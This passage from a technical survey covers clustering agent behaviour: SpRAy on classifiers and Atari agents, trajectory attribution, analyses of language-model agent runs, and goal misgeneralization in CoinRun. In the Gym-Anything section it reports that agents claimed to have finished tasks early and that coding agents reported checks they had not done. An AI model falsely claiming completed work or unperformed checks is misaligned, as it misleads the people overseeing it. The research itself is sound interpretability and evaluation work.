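The remaining steps of SpRAy treat each map as an item to cluster.

1. Shrink the maps to a common size. In their experiments with photographs, the researchers used 20 by 20 squares and got much the same results with sizes from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

2. Link each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps. A link counts in both directions even if only one of the two maps is among the other's nearest neighbours.

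3. Choose the number of clusters from the graph's eigengap.

4. Run spectral clustering and look at examples from each group.

The researchers also drew the groups on a t-SNE map. They took the map's distances from the same graph they used for clustering, so a match between the clusters and the islands on the map is not independent confirmation.

SpRAy's best results come from photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an older type of image classifier that recognised horses well, and SpRAy divided its relevance maps into four groups. In one group, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on the hurdles of a show-jumping course. In the other two, it relied on a copyright tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal this, because the tag covers few pixels. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a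 picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

The researchers already knew about the tag from looking at individual maps, but only SpRAy showed them that a neural network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the plain strips at the top and bottom of the picture. They had added these strips to make the pictures square, and filling them with random noise instead lowered the network's score for "aeroplane". In both cases, the researchers used the clusters to form a hypothesis about what the model relied on, then tested it by changing the picture.

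### Phases of play in two Atari games

The researchers recorded a DQN agent playing the Atari games Breakout and Video Pinball for about 95 seconds each. They applied SpRAy to the relevance maps and, for comparison, to the raw frames.

| Game | Clusters of raw frames | Clusters of relevance maps |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Many small groups, mostly short stretches of time | Two or three, including one with the wall mostly intact and one with the tunnel finished and the ball above the wall |
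| Video Pinball | Many small groups, which follow the ball's position and the state of the screen | Three: the ball on its way to a target at the top right, the ball high on the left, and the ball low on the left |

The Breakout recording has 931 time points. The largest cluster of maps covers the game up to about time 300. A separate cluster contains moments from about time 850 onwards, when the agent has broken through the wall and scores quickly. The raw frames don't divide this way because bricks disappear one at a time, so each frame resembles the ones just before and after it.

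In Video Pinball, the agent first spends about 30% of the recording sending the ball through the top right target exactly four times, which earns an extra ball. It then moves the ball to the left and spends about half of the recording sending it through another target repeatedly. The second and third clusters both belong to this second phase and differ only in whether the ball is high or low. The three clusters therefore correspond to two phases of play, so counting clusters would overstate the number of strategies.

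Some grouping by time is unavoidable, because maps from consecutive steps are usually similar. The end of the pinball recording can help test whether the clusters reflect more than time, because the ball escapes from the left-hand target and the agent goes back to what it was doing at the start. If those late maps join the first cluster, as the researchers' description suggests, the cluster represents a type of play rather than a period.

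The evidence is still thin because it comes from one recording per game, and there is no comparison with maps from an untrained network. The researchers had also watched the play and its heat maps and described the phases before they ran SpRAy, and they expected the clusters to match. Unlike the aeroplane result, which was a discovery, SpRAy's Atari result recovered something they already knew.

The maps may also be a weak point. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, scrambled the layers of a Pacman agent's network and found that a closely related version of LRP wasn't sensitive enough to changes in the last layers, where the network chooses between actions. If the same is true of the maps that SpRAy used, its clusters may reflect which objects the network detects more than why it chose one action over another.

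### From one decision to a cluster of training data

The reverse approach starts with a single decision. In the original *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) asked which past episodes led an agent to make a given decision. They worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains only on recorded episodes, without acting in the environment. Ideally, they would find the smallest set of recordings whose removal changes the decision, but testing every possible set would mean retraining the agent an enormous number of times. Clustering the recordings reduces this to one retraining per cluster.

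The method has five steps:

1. A sequence model, usually a transformer, processes each recording and produces a list of numbers for every observation, action and reward. Their average is the recording's embedding $e_i$.

2. X-means, a version of k-means that chooses the number of clusters itself, groups the embeddings.

3. The embeddings of a whole dataset are combined into one list, $\bar d = \text{softmax}\big(\tfrac{1}{MT}\sum_i e_i\big)$, where $M$ and $T$ are constants and softmax turns the numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The researchers compute $\bar d$ for the full dataset and a $\bar d_j$ for the dataset without each cluster $j$.

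4. For each cluster, they train a new policy $\pi_j$ on everything except that cluster, with the same algorithm, settings and starting weights.

5. In the state $s$ that needs explaining, they compare the action of each new policy with the original action. The clusters whose removal changes the action most are the candidates:

$$K = \arg\max_j\, \text{dist}\big(\pi(s), \pi_j(s)\big).$$

Among these clusters, the method attributes the decision to the one whose removal changes the dataset least, measured by the Wasserstein distance between $\bar d$ and $\bar d_j$.

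Suppose an agent steers left. The policy trained without cluster 1 and the policy trained without cluster 2 both steer right, while the one trained without cluster 3 still steers left. Clusters 1 and 2 are therefore the candidates. If removing cluster 1 changes the dataset less than removing cluster 2, the method attributes the decision to cluster 1.

These clusters describe the training data, not the agent's own strategies. In the grid-world task, for example, the recordings came from other agents. One cluster contains episodes that end in lava, and a well-trained agent may have learned to avoid lava from those episodes. An analyst who mistook the clusters for the agent's strategies would conclude that the agent sometimes walks into lava. To find its strategies, she would have to record and cluster the agent's own episodes.

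In one of Deshmukh and colleagues' examples from the grid world, the agent moves right from a cell near the corner. The method selected three recordings to explain this move, one that passes through the cell and two that stay away from it. A saliency map of the current state can't identify experience from elsewhere.

### What the Seaquest numbers show

For Seaquest, the researchers divided the recordings into 30-step pieces, which formed eight clusters. The table lists the clusters by data distance, smallest first. The value is the agent's average estimate of its return at the start of a game.

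| Cluster removed | Value | Actions that differ from the original | Data distance | Decisions attributed to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 87.3 | 93% | 0.20 | 31% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92% | 0.31 | 26% |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92% | 0.48 | 11% |
| 4 | 58.2 | 90% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 6 | 70.9 | 92% | 0.70 | 10% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94% | 0.90 | 3% |
| 1 | 57.6 | 90% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 92% | 1.00 | 4% |

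Removing any one cluster changed at least 90% of the actions, which is hard to attribute to the content of a particular cluster. Retraining on slightly different data may be enough to change the policy's actions, especially in a game with many near-equivalent moves. The experiment needed a control in which the researchers removed random pieces of the same total size, but they don't report one.

The attributions also follow the data distance almost exactly. Removing cluster 5 or 7 changes the dataset least, and the method attributed 57% of decisions to these two. They are also the two clusters whose removal raised the value estimate, which contradicts the paper's statement that the original policy's estimate matches or exceeds all the others. Removing cluster 3 lowered the estimate from 86 to 3, yet the method attributed only 3% of decisions to it. The method is designed to prefer small changes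 to the dataset, but here that preference seems to determine most of the attributions.

In the grid world, no removal changed more than about 14% of the actions, so the method had clearer differences to use. However, the published shares of attributed decisions (50%, 37.5% and 12.5%) could come from as few as eight decisions.

### The reproduction

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) repeated this work in the reproducibility study mentioned earlier. They had partial code for the grid world and had to rebuild the other experiments from scratch. They tested four claims.

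The first claim was that training on fewer trajectories lowers the value estimate for the starting state. They found that this was only partly true, which is consistent with the two exceptions in the original Seaquest table.

The second, that the trajectories in a cluster share a recognisable pattern of behaviour, also held in part. The researchers tried other clustering algorithms and sequence models as well as more data, which made one of the grid-world behaviours disappear.

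The third claim was that trajectories far from the current state influence the agent's decision. The original paper supported this mainly with examples, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues added a quantitative measure and again found partial support.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the human study with 20 people and did not find enough evidence for the fourth claim, that people correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision. In the original study, ten people who knew the grid world well had to choose the trajectory that best explained an action, and 70% of the time they chose one that the method had selected. In a second task, they marked every trajectory they considered relevant. On average, nine of the ten marked one of the method's two trajectories, but they marked the other about as often as a random one.

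Even a clear result would have been difficult to interpret, because Deshmukh and colleagues treated any outcome as support for the method. They took agreement between people and the method as a sign that the method works, and disagreement as a sign that people need it.

Clifford and colleagues note that the clusters can be hard to interpret. One reason may be that a long trajectory contains several kinds of behaviour. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore first divides the training trajectories into separate behaviours, clusters these, and assigns each of the agent's actions to a cluster by similarity. An action can resemble a behaviour in the training data without having been learned from it, so this assignment does not show which data influenced the action. Removing data and retraining the agent tests for such an influence, provided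 there is a suitable control.

### What helps people understand an agent

Huber, Weitz and colleagues used agents that play Pacman to test whether local and global explanations complement each other. If they do, people who see both kinds should understand an agent better than people who see only one. The researchers believed theirs was the first user study to combine the two for reinforcement-learning agents.

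The global part was a video summary made with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The original HIGHLIGHTS selects moments by importance alone, so it can fill a summary with nearly identical scenes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new moment is more important. In two earlier experiments, with 40 and 48 participants, summaries of this kind had helped people pick the better of two Pacman agents.

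The local part was an LRP map laid over the video. Participants saw one of four combinations:

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen moments | Random summary | Random summary and maps |
| Important, varied moments | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary and maps |

Participants judged which of two agents played better and described an agent's strategy. People who saw the important moments did better on both tasks than those who saw random ones, and were more satisfied with what they saw. Adding the maps made no significant difference in most cases, although the maps helped people recognise some of the information an agent was using.

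This fits the results of Greydanus and colleagues, who also asked people what the hint-reading Breakout agent mainly based its decisions on. Without saliency maps, 67.7% of participants thought it used the ball, while with them the same percentage correctly named the hint pixels.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) later tested a different local explanation, reward decomposition. This method splits a value estimate into parts for the different sources of reward. In Pacman, it can show whether the agent prefers a move because of the pills it expects to eat or for another reason. The researchers ran two user studies, one with a driving task and one with Pacman, and again crossed the type of summary with the presence or absence of the local explanation. They made several versions of the randomly sampled summaries so that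 the results would not depend on one lucky or unlucky selection.

This time, the local explanation helped more. Reward decomposition was generally better at showing people an agent's priorities, and the HIGHLIGHTS summaries gave additional help when the agents' preferences differed only slightly. The two teams therefore reached different conclusions about which scope matters more, probably because their local explanations show different things. A heat map shows where the relevant information is on the screen, but people still have to guess the agent's priorities from it, whereas reward decomposition shows those priorities directly.

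Neither study used clusters. A HIGHLIGHTS summary shows important moments, but not how often each way of playing occurs or whether two clips show the same one. People might benefit more from maps if the maps were sorted by strategy.

### Questions that need both

Some questions need only one kind of explanation. Measuring how often an agent digs a tunnel requires many episodes but no heat map. A heat map or a small change to the input may be enough to explain why an agent once turned into a wall.

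An analyst needs both clusters and single-frame relevance maps to find out whether a strategy will still work when the game changes. Clustering can identify the episodes in which the agent digs a tunnel, and relevance maps from those episodes can suggest what the digging depends on, such as the colour of the bricks. The analyst can then change the colour and see whether the agent still digs. Without the clusters, she might average the maps over all kinds of play and miss a feature that matters only during the digging, and she would have to guess which features to change if she had no maps.

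Both are also needed when an agent fails through a series of decisions that each look unremarkable. With random actions switched off, the Breakout agent studied by Lapuschkin and colleagues eventually missed a ball and chose "right" when its paddle was already at the edge. Because the screen then stayed the same, the network kept choosing "right" and the game stalled. The recording shows that the agent was stuck, and the maps show that the paddle had almost no relevance once the ball was gone, which suggests that the network was no longer tracking the paddle.

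Finally, an analyst may want to know whether episodes in the same cluster have the same cause. Clustering the relevance maps from those episodes could show whether the agent relies on different parts of the screen in some of them, and changing the objects highlighted in the maps could confirm that it does.

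## Clustering the runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model inside a framework, a program that gives it tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. Developers now often train the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each correct answer or finished task. Analysts can look for such an agent's strategies in much the same five steps as before, using text instead of game screens.

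### What a run contains

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) defines a run of $n$ steps as

$$\mathcal{T} = [(t_1,a_1,r_1),\dots,(t_n,a_n,r_n)],$$

where $t$ is a thought (reasoning that the model writes down), $a$ is an action such as opening a file, and $r$ is the result, such as the file's contents or an error message. According to *Divergent Paths*, runs often have between 10 and more than 100 steps and add up to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Many agents never receive an image, though agents that operate desktop software may get a screenshot at each step.

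Runs recorded as text are harder to compare because agents can do the same thing in different words. One agent may search a codebase with a standard command and another with its framework's own search tool. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 frameworks and needed 45 parsers to read their logs. It then sorted 184 kinds of command into six categories, such as exploration.

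Comparison is easier in another way, because a language model usually samples its words at random, so an analyst can get many different runs from the same prompt. The differences between those runs come from the model's sampling and from any randomness in the tools or simulated users it interacts with.

### Explaining one step

For a language-model agent, the counterpart of a single-frame explanation is an explanation of one step, covering which parts of the input text led the model to an action and what change would have led to a different one. An analyst might delete an error message from the input and see whether the model still edits the same file, much as Greydanus and colleagues blurred a patch of the screen.

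The model's input normally includes the run so far, so two runs with different histories have different inputs even if their latest results are identical. An explanation of one step can therefore refer to something that happened forty steps earlier, which a saliency map for an Atari agent without memory can't do. But the explanation still leaves out what happens next, which often determines whether the step mattered.

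In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents that worked through a command line. They marked three steps in each run: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of failure. In one example, these came at steps 4, 7 and 14. In half of the runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, the point of no recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign by about step 16. The annotators could identify the decisive error only because they had read the whole run.

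The record also includes the model's stated reasoning for each step, though this may not reveal the agent's intent. Even a correct explanation of one step doesn't show whether the agent does the same thing in other runs.

### Embedding and clustering the steps

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that groups steps from very large collections of runs. A text encoder turns each step into an embedding, and k-means clusters the embeddings. A language model then names each cluster from a small sample of steps near its centre. The system assigns each step of a new run to the nearest existing cluster. Each run becomes a sequence of cluster labels, and an analyst can count the transitions between them, as Zahavy and colleagues did for Atari games.

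This takes little compute because the language model names the clusters but doesn't read every step. However, text embeddings reflect the subject of a text as well as what the agent is doing. A step that edits a tax calculation and one that tests it may have closer embeddings than two tests from different projects. Dar identifies long blocks of code as a particular problem.

In a more careful version, a coding agent examines the clusters before naming them. It reads steps from the edge of each cluster as well as the centre, because mixed activities are easiest to spot at the edge. It splits mixed clusters and merges near-duplicates. It can also define a cluster by a text pattern, such as a recurring error message, which identifies some behaviours exactly. The method has no score to optimise, so the result depends on the coding agent's judgement of which steps belong together. Dar also warns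 that agents change over time, so old clusters can misrepresent new runs.

*Divergent Paths* tested whether a run's sequence of cluster labels can be used to predict how the run ends. The researchers chose tasks that a model sometimes completed and sometimes failed, and recorded 50 runs of each task per model. They embedded every action and result and grouped the steps of each task into states (with HDBSCAN in the example they show). They then trained simple classifiers on about 33 runs to predict the outcomes of the others. They left out the agents' reasoning because it added no information about the outcome beyond the actions and results.

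The table gives the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance, for GPT-5-mini, one of three models tested.

| What the prediction uses | Customer service | Function calls | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all embeddings | 0.891 | 0.927 | 0.772 |
| States visited, without their order | 0.919 | 0.913 | 0.768 |
| Sequences of two states | 0.917 | 0.948 | 0.735 |
| Sequences of five states | 0.891 | 0.942 | 0.688 |
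| Learned representation, without clusters | 0.925 | 0.873 | 0.781 |

The clusters keep much of the information about whether a run succeeds. Each comparison involves one model and one task, so the predictions can't rely on differences in task difficulty or model strength. Knowing which states a run had visited was usually enough to predict success. The order of the states clearly helped in only one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, GPT-5-mini on function calls, perhaps partly because 33 runs are too few to learn much about sequences. The predictions in the table also use complete runs, in which the last steps may reveal the outcome.

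The learned representation in the last row had the best score in seven of the nine combinations, but it was also trained on runs of other tasks. Using a version of it to stop training runs early when the outcome seemed clear reduced the computation for training by up to 47.3%, with about the same final performance. However, a person can't tell from the predicted outcome alone what the successful runs had in common.

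### Having a model read the runs

An analyst can have a language model read the runs instead of computing distances between them. The model describes each run and merges the descriptions that recur into a list of patterns. Dar notes that several commercial products and research projects use models to read every run or a sample of them, and objects that this is too expensive and slow for large collections. Reading a sample is cheaper but can miss rare patterns.

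A person reading a run can notice what clusters of steps will miss, such as a step that should have happened but didn't. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) built more than 10,000 tasks in 200 desktop and business programs and found that agents often stopped early and claimed to have finished. Each step in such a run may look normal and fall into an ordinary cluster, because the problem is the missing work.

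They then had a second model review each finished run and tell the agent what remained to be done. On 200 long tasks, one for each program, this raised Gemini-3-Flash's success rate from 11.5% to 14.0%, or from 23 tasks to 28. The increase is consistent with the diagnosis but too small to be strong evidence for it.

A language model that reads a run can misjudge it, especially if it relies on what the agent wrote. The coding agents that built the *Gym-Anything* environments sometimes reported checks they hadn't done, so Aggarwal and colleagues had the auditing model judge screenshots and logs instead of those reports.

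Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, had a language model label almost 950,000 steps. As a different safeguard, they required the model to give, for every label, a short quote that appeared word for word in the step. This stops the model from inventing evidence, but the model can still attach the wrong label to a real quote.

Human checks help, though they are rarely independent of the model. In *Failure as a Process*, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each failed run. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But both people started from the model's draft, which may have made their answers more alike.

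### Learning a finite-state model

The graphs from clustered Atari states are finite-state models, which are sets of states with a probability for each move between them. They are misleading if one cluster mixes situations with different next steps, as the corridor in the maze did. To avoid this, *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) defines states by what tends to follow them.

A language model first reads the runs of a task and proposes categories for the actions and results. It merges categories that mean the same thing, then rereads each run and assigns a pair of categories to every step. The Alergia algorithm arranges the resulting sequences in a tree, where each node stands for one history. It merges nodes with similar continuations and computes the transition probabilities from the merged tree.

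Suppose a coding agent always runs the tests, edits the code, runs the tests again and submits its work. Clustering single steps might put both test runs in one cluster, which would hide that the agent edits after the first and submits after the second. In the tree, the two test runs are separate nodes. With enough recorded trajectories, Alergia should keep them apart because different steps follow them, and the model then shows one fixed sequence. Merging nodes keeps the model smaller than Bauer and colleagues' prefix tree.

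Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tried this on an agent that tests computer security, with 20 runs on each of 12 machines. After finding what it needed on one machine, the agent finished the task immediately in 30% of cases and explored further first in the rest. The model shows that this detour is common, but Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say they don't know exactly why the agent takes it.

With 20 runs, a transition probability of 30% may be based on only a few cases. The same language model produced the runs and assigned the categories, so any mistake it makes in interpreting a result could affect both. Using a second language model for the labelling would be an easy check. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept.

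### Strategies during training

To learn how an agent's strategies change during training, an analyst has to compare clusters from different versions of the same network. *The Model Knows Another Way* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that learn to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. Each run is a written solution without tool calls.

The researchers recorded many solutions by the base model, the version before this training. They fed the solutions back into the model, averaged activations from the early and middle parts of each, and clustered the results with a Dirichlet process mixture. They then read example solutions and merged clusters whose solutions used the same method, which left seven candidate strategies.

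To test the candidate strategies, they told the model to use each one and checked whether its new solutions fell into the matching clusters more often. For comparison, they also showed it example solutions and gave it placebo instructions of similar length that named no strategy. Five candidates passed: solving step by step, setting up equations, applying a formula, working backwards from the answer, and considering what would change if the problem were slightly different. Passing this test is better evidence than a plausible name, because it shows that an instruction can reliably produce the behaviour.

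During training, Cui and colleagues kept computing embeddings with the base model and never formed new clusters. If each version of the model had embedded its own solutions, the same text would have received different embeddings before and after training, and could have changed clusters as a result. Using the base model throughout prevents this. However, because the clusters are fixed, a new strategy is assigned to an existing cluster.

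For each strategy $z$, the researchers measured how much the instruction changed the distribution of solutions over the clusters. If $D_t(z)$ is this difference at time $t$, the share of the instruction's original effect that has disappeared is

$$\delta_t = 1 - \frac{D_t(z)}{D_0(z)}.$$

The effect can shrink because the model now uses the strategy without being told to, or because the instruction has stopped working. Let $U_t$ be the share of solutions in the strategy's clusters without the instruction, and $G_0$ the share with it before training. Then

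$$\iota_t = \frac{U_t - U_0}{G_0 - U_0}, \qquad L_t = \delta_t - \iota_t,$$

where $\iota_t$ measures how far the model has adopted the strategy and $L_t$ measures the loss that adoption doesn't explain.

For example, suppose the strategy's share before training is 10% without the instruction and 50% with it, and that 75% of the instruction's effect later disappears. If the share without the instruction has risen to 40%, then $\iota_t = 0.75$ and $L_t = 0$, so the model has adopted the strategy. If that share is still 10%, then $\iota_t = 0$ and $L_t = 0.75$, so the instruction has largely stopped working and the model uses the strategy no more often without it than before training.

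In ordinary training, the model adopted some strategies, while others became hard to elicit before it had adopted them. Cui and colleagues then changed the training to try different strategies on each problem and to reward successful solutions written under an instruction. With this method, the model's adoption of strategies explained most of the lost effect.

The new method also solved 26% of the problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, compared with 17% for ordinary training and 19% for training with five generic strategies that did not come from the clusters. The advantage over the generic strategies suggests that the clustering found something useful. The experiments cover only one family of fairly small models, Qwen2.5 with up to 7 billion parameters, so they don't show whether larger agents that use tools lose strategies in the same way.

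### Long runs and hard tasks

Clusters of runs often differ in length. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs of coding agents were longer than successful ones, by 12.6% to 31.0% on one set of tasks and 18.5% to 82.5% on another, depending on the agent. Such a difference alone does not show that an agent's longer strategy is worse.

A small example shows how misleading this can be. A thorough agent always takes 30 steps on an easy task and 60 on a hard one, while a quick agent takes 20 and 50. Each tries ten easy tasks and ten hard ones. The thorough agent solves nine easy tasks and four hard ones, and the quick agent solves six easy tasks and one hard one.

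| Runs compared | Average steps, successes | Average steps, failures |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough agent, all tasks | 39.2 | 55.7 |
| Quick agent, all tasks | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Easy tasks, both agents | 26 | 22 |
| Hard tasks, both agents | 58 | 54 |

Among each agent's runs, failures are longer than successes because most failures are on hard tasks. Among runs on each kind of task, successes are longer because more of them come from the thorough agent. Once we know both the agent and the kind of task, length does not help predict success.

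Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found the same reversal in 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 263 of those tasks.

The second comparison controls for task difficulty but mixes different agents. A stronger model may take more steps and solve more tasks without the extra steps causing the success. Mehtiyev and Assunção point this out and conclude that length alone is an ambiguous signal. Repeated runs of one agent on one task, as in *Divergent Paths*, would control for both agent and task, but they had only one run for each agent-task pair.

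They found that the structure of a run was more informative. Agents that read more of the code before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), as did agents that spent more of their steps on tests (0.50). Agents that made more edits in their first ten steps solved fewer (−0.78). The researchers also looked more closely at six agents and found that each behaved much the same way on simple and complex tasks, which they describe as a fixed strategy.

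These correlations have the same weakness as the comparison within tasks. Stronger models may both read first and write better code, so a weak agent might not improve if its framework made it read first. One agent solved 78% of the tasks although it spent only 0.1% of its steps on tests.

### One signal with opposite meanings

Ma and colleagues tested whether findings like these hold across agents. They analysed 64,380 runs by 126 combinations of a model and a framework, and measured how various features were related to success in each combination. A lower error rate was associated with more solved tasks in 47 combinations and fewer in 48. The direction of the relationship also varied between combinations for five other continuous features and for three of seven rules from earlier research, including the rule that an agent should run a test after changing the code.

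Ma and colleagues attribute this to how the frameworks organise the work. If an agent works in a loose, exploratory way, a long series of steps after an error may mean that it is lost. In a framework built around a tight cycle of changes and checks, the same series may be a persistent repair that eventually succeeds. Clustering runs from several frameworks together can therefore put both kinds of run in one group with a high error rate.

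They also used k-means to find five types of run, but they clustered the 126 combinations rather than individual runs, describing each combination by its median over hundreds of runs. The median gives a stable summary of each combination but can hide separate strategies, so the number of types should not be read as the number of strategies any agent used.

Some features did have the same relationship with success in almost every combination. In at least 88% of the combinations, shorter runs were more successful. But each combination has about 500 runs on 500 tasks, so its successes and failures come from different tasks. The pattern may therefore only reflect that hard tasks take longer for almost every agent.

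The two studies seem to disagree about whether the model or the framework matters more, but much of the disagreement arises because they measured different things. Ma and colleagues found that the framework explained 64% of the variation in how the number of steps was related to success, and the model family only 10%. Mehtiyev and Assunção call the model the main driver of both results and behaviour. In their data, agents with the same recent model but different frameworks had the same result on 85% to 93% of tasks, while agents with the same framework but different models agreed on 47% to 88%. The model can therefore largely determine which tasks an agent solves, while the framework determines whether longer runs are more or less likely to succeed.

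*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* tries to remove the effects of both the task and the framework. The researchers collected 345,667 runs and, after filtering and sampling, analysed 27,803 of them, from 80 models in 50 frameworks. They described each run by up to 318 features of its actions and language. For each feature, they fitted

$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{framework}} + \gamma_{\text{model}} + e_i$$

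and subtracted the estimated effects of the task and the framework from the value $y_i$ for run $i$. This assumes that a framework shifts a feature by the same amount for every model. If a framework changes some models more than others, the subtraction doesn't fully remove its influence.

The 79 features kept for analysis were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions instead of separate groups, reduced them to six traits: planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Newer models tended to be more planful.

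These traits describe models rather than strategies. A feature could pass the last test with only 10% of its remaining variation lying between models, so up to 90% could lie between runs of the same model. The test also removes features that hardly differ between models. If every model used a certain strategy in half of its runs, the test would probably remove the features that mark that strategy.

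## What clusters can and cannot show about intent

A clustering algorithm groups episodes because they are similar. An analyst who then writes that the agent "is trying to" do something is making a claim about intent, the outcome an agent acts to bring about rather than one its behaviour happens to produce. There are several claims between similarity and intent, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

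### Five claims

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past monsters and lava. It earns a reward only for reaching a coin, which is normally at the right end. Suppose an analyst finds a cluster of games in which the agent runs to the right end.

| Claim | In CoinRun | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The episodes are alike | In these games, the agent runs to the right end | A stated representation and distance, and a look at the members |
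| The pattern recurs | It does so in a new batch of games | New episodes and seeds, and comparison data without groups |
| The pattern predicts new episodes | A new game that starts this way will end at the right end | Predictions for unseen episodes that beat a simple guess |
| The behaviour serves a goal | Running right gets the agent to the coin | The outcome follows more often than it does with other behaviour from the same starts |
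| The agent intends that goal | It runs right in order to get the coin | The agent follows the coin when the coin moves |

Clustering and the usual checks on clusters can support the first three claims. To show that a behaviour serves a goal, the analyst also needs to compare the agent's policy with another, because the starting situation might lead to the outcome whatever the agent does.

One behaviour usually has many outcomes. Running right gets the agent to the coin, but also to the wall behind the coin and away from the left edge. A claim about intent identifies one of these outcomes as the reason for the behaviour, but recordings in which they always occur together can't show which one it is.

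### Why more episodes do not help

Let $C$ be the goal of reaching the coin and $R$ the goal of going right. Suppose an agent with either goal would produce the same distribution of trajectories on the normal levels, so that $P(\tau \mid C) = P(\tau \mid R)$ for every trajectory $\tau$. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two goals after an observation:

$$\frac{P(C \mid \tau)}{P(R \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(\tau \mid C)}{P(\tau \mid R)} \cdot \frac{P(C)}{P(R)}.$$

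The first fraction on the right is 1, so the odds stay where they were.

Clusters cannot distinguish between two goals, $C$ and $R$, that produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities. An algorithm computes a clustering $k$ from the recorded trajectories, perhaps with random starting centres chosen independently of the agent's goal, so $P(k \mid C) = P(k \mid R)$. Ten thousand more episodes won't change the odds between the two goals. Neither will a better embedding or a description in temporal logic, because the program computes these from the same recordings.

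Moving the coin changes this. Suppose a coin-seeking agent would miss a randomly placed coin in 10% of levels, and an agent that only goes right would miss it in 45%. Each missed coin then multiplies the odds in favour of "go right" by $0.45/0.10 = 4.5$, and each collected coin multiplies them by $0.55/0.90 \approx 0.61$. Five misses in a row would raise even odds to about 1,800 to 1.

Activations are a possible exception, because two networks can behave alike while computing different things. But clusters of activations are evidence for one goal over another only if the analyst knows which activations go with which goal, and she can't learn that from levels where the goals coincide.

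### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where a coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random reachable places instead, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach.

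Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. The agent's collection rate alone therefore doesn't show that it was trying to get the coin. The researchers attributed the remaining 3.63 points to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

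Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would run into the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agent ran into the coin more often than that, so the coin may have slightly influenced where the agent went.

The agent might still have been heading for the wall rather than following a "go right" strategy, because the coin had always been next to a wall. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it in 114 episodes and went through every time, which favours "go right".

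The researchers compared the network's average value estimate for 950 images with and without a visible coin, at different stages of a level. The coin made no discernible difference, but the estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else. In the episodes with a permeable wall, it peaked just before the agent reached the wall and fell as the agent went through. An analyst who clustered these episodes by the agent's value estimates, as *IxDRL* did with Breakout, might conclude that the agent wanted to be at the wall, although it went through.

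When researchers can't tell two goals apart by behaviour, their view of which one the agent has depends on which they expect training to produce. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler to recognise than the intended goal or that offer more frequent feedback. In another of their tasks, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. With the ratio reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

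More varied training changes what agents learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. An independent replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. But these are new agents with different training, so their success doesn't show what the first agent was pursuing.

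### One goal, several clusters

Clustering can separate trajectories that share a goal, as well as group together trajectories with different goals. Suppose a robot has to reach a door, and a pillar stands halfway. The routes to the left and right of the pillar are equally long, and the robot takes each half of the time. Almost any measure of distance between paths will separate the two routes, even though the robot has only one goal. Similarly, the StarCraft expert's direct attack and its detour through the Starport both end with an attack on the command centre.

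An agent can have more or fewer goals than its trajectories have clusters. If a robot's trajectories form two clusters, one for each route to a door, the analyst can block one route to find out whether the clusters share a goal. If the goal in both is to reach the door, the robot should take the other route.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

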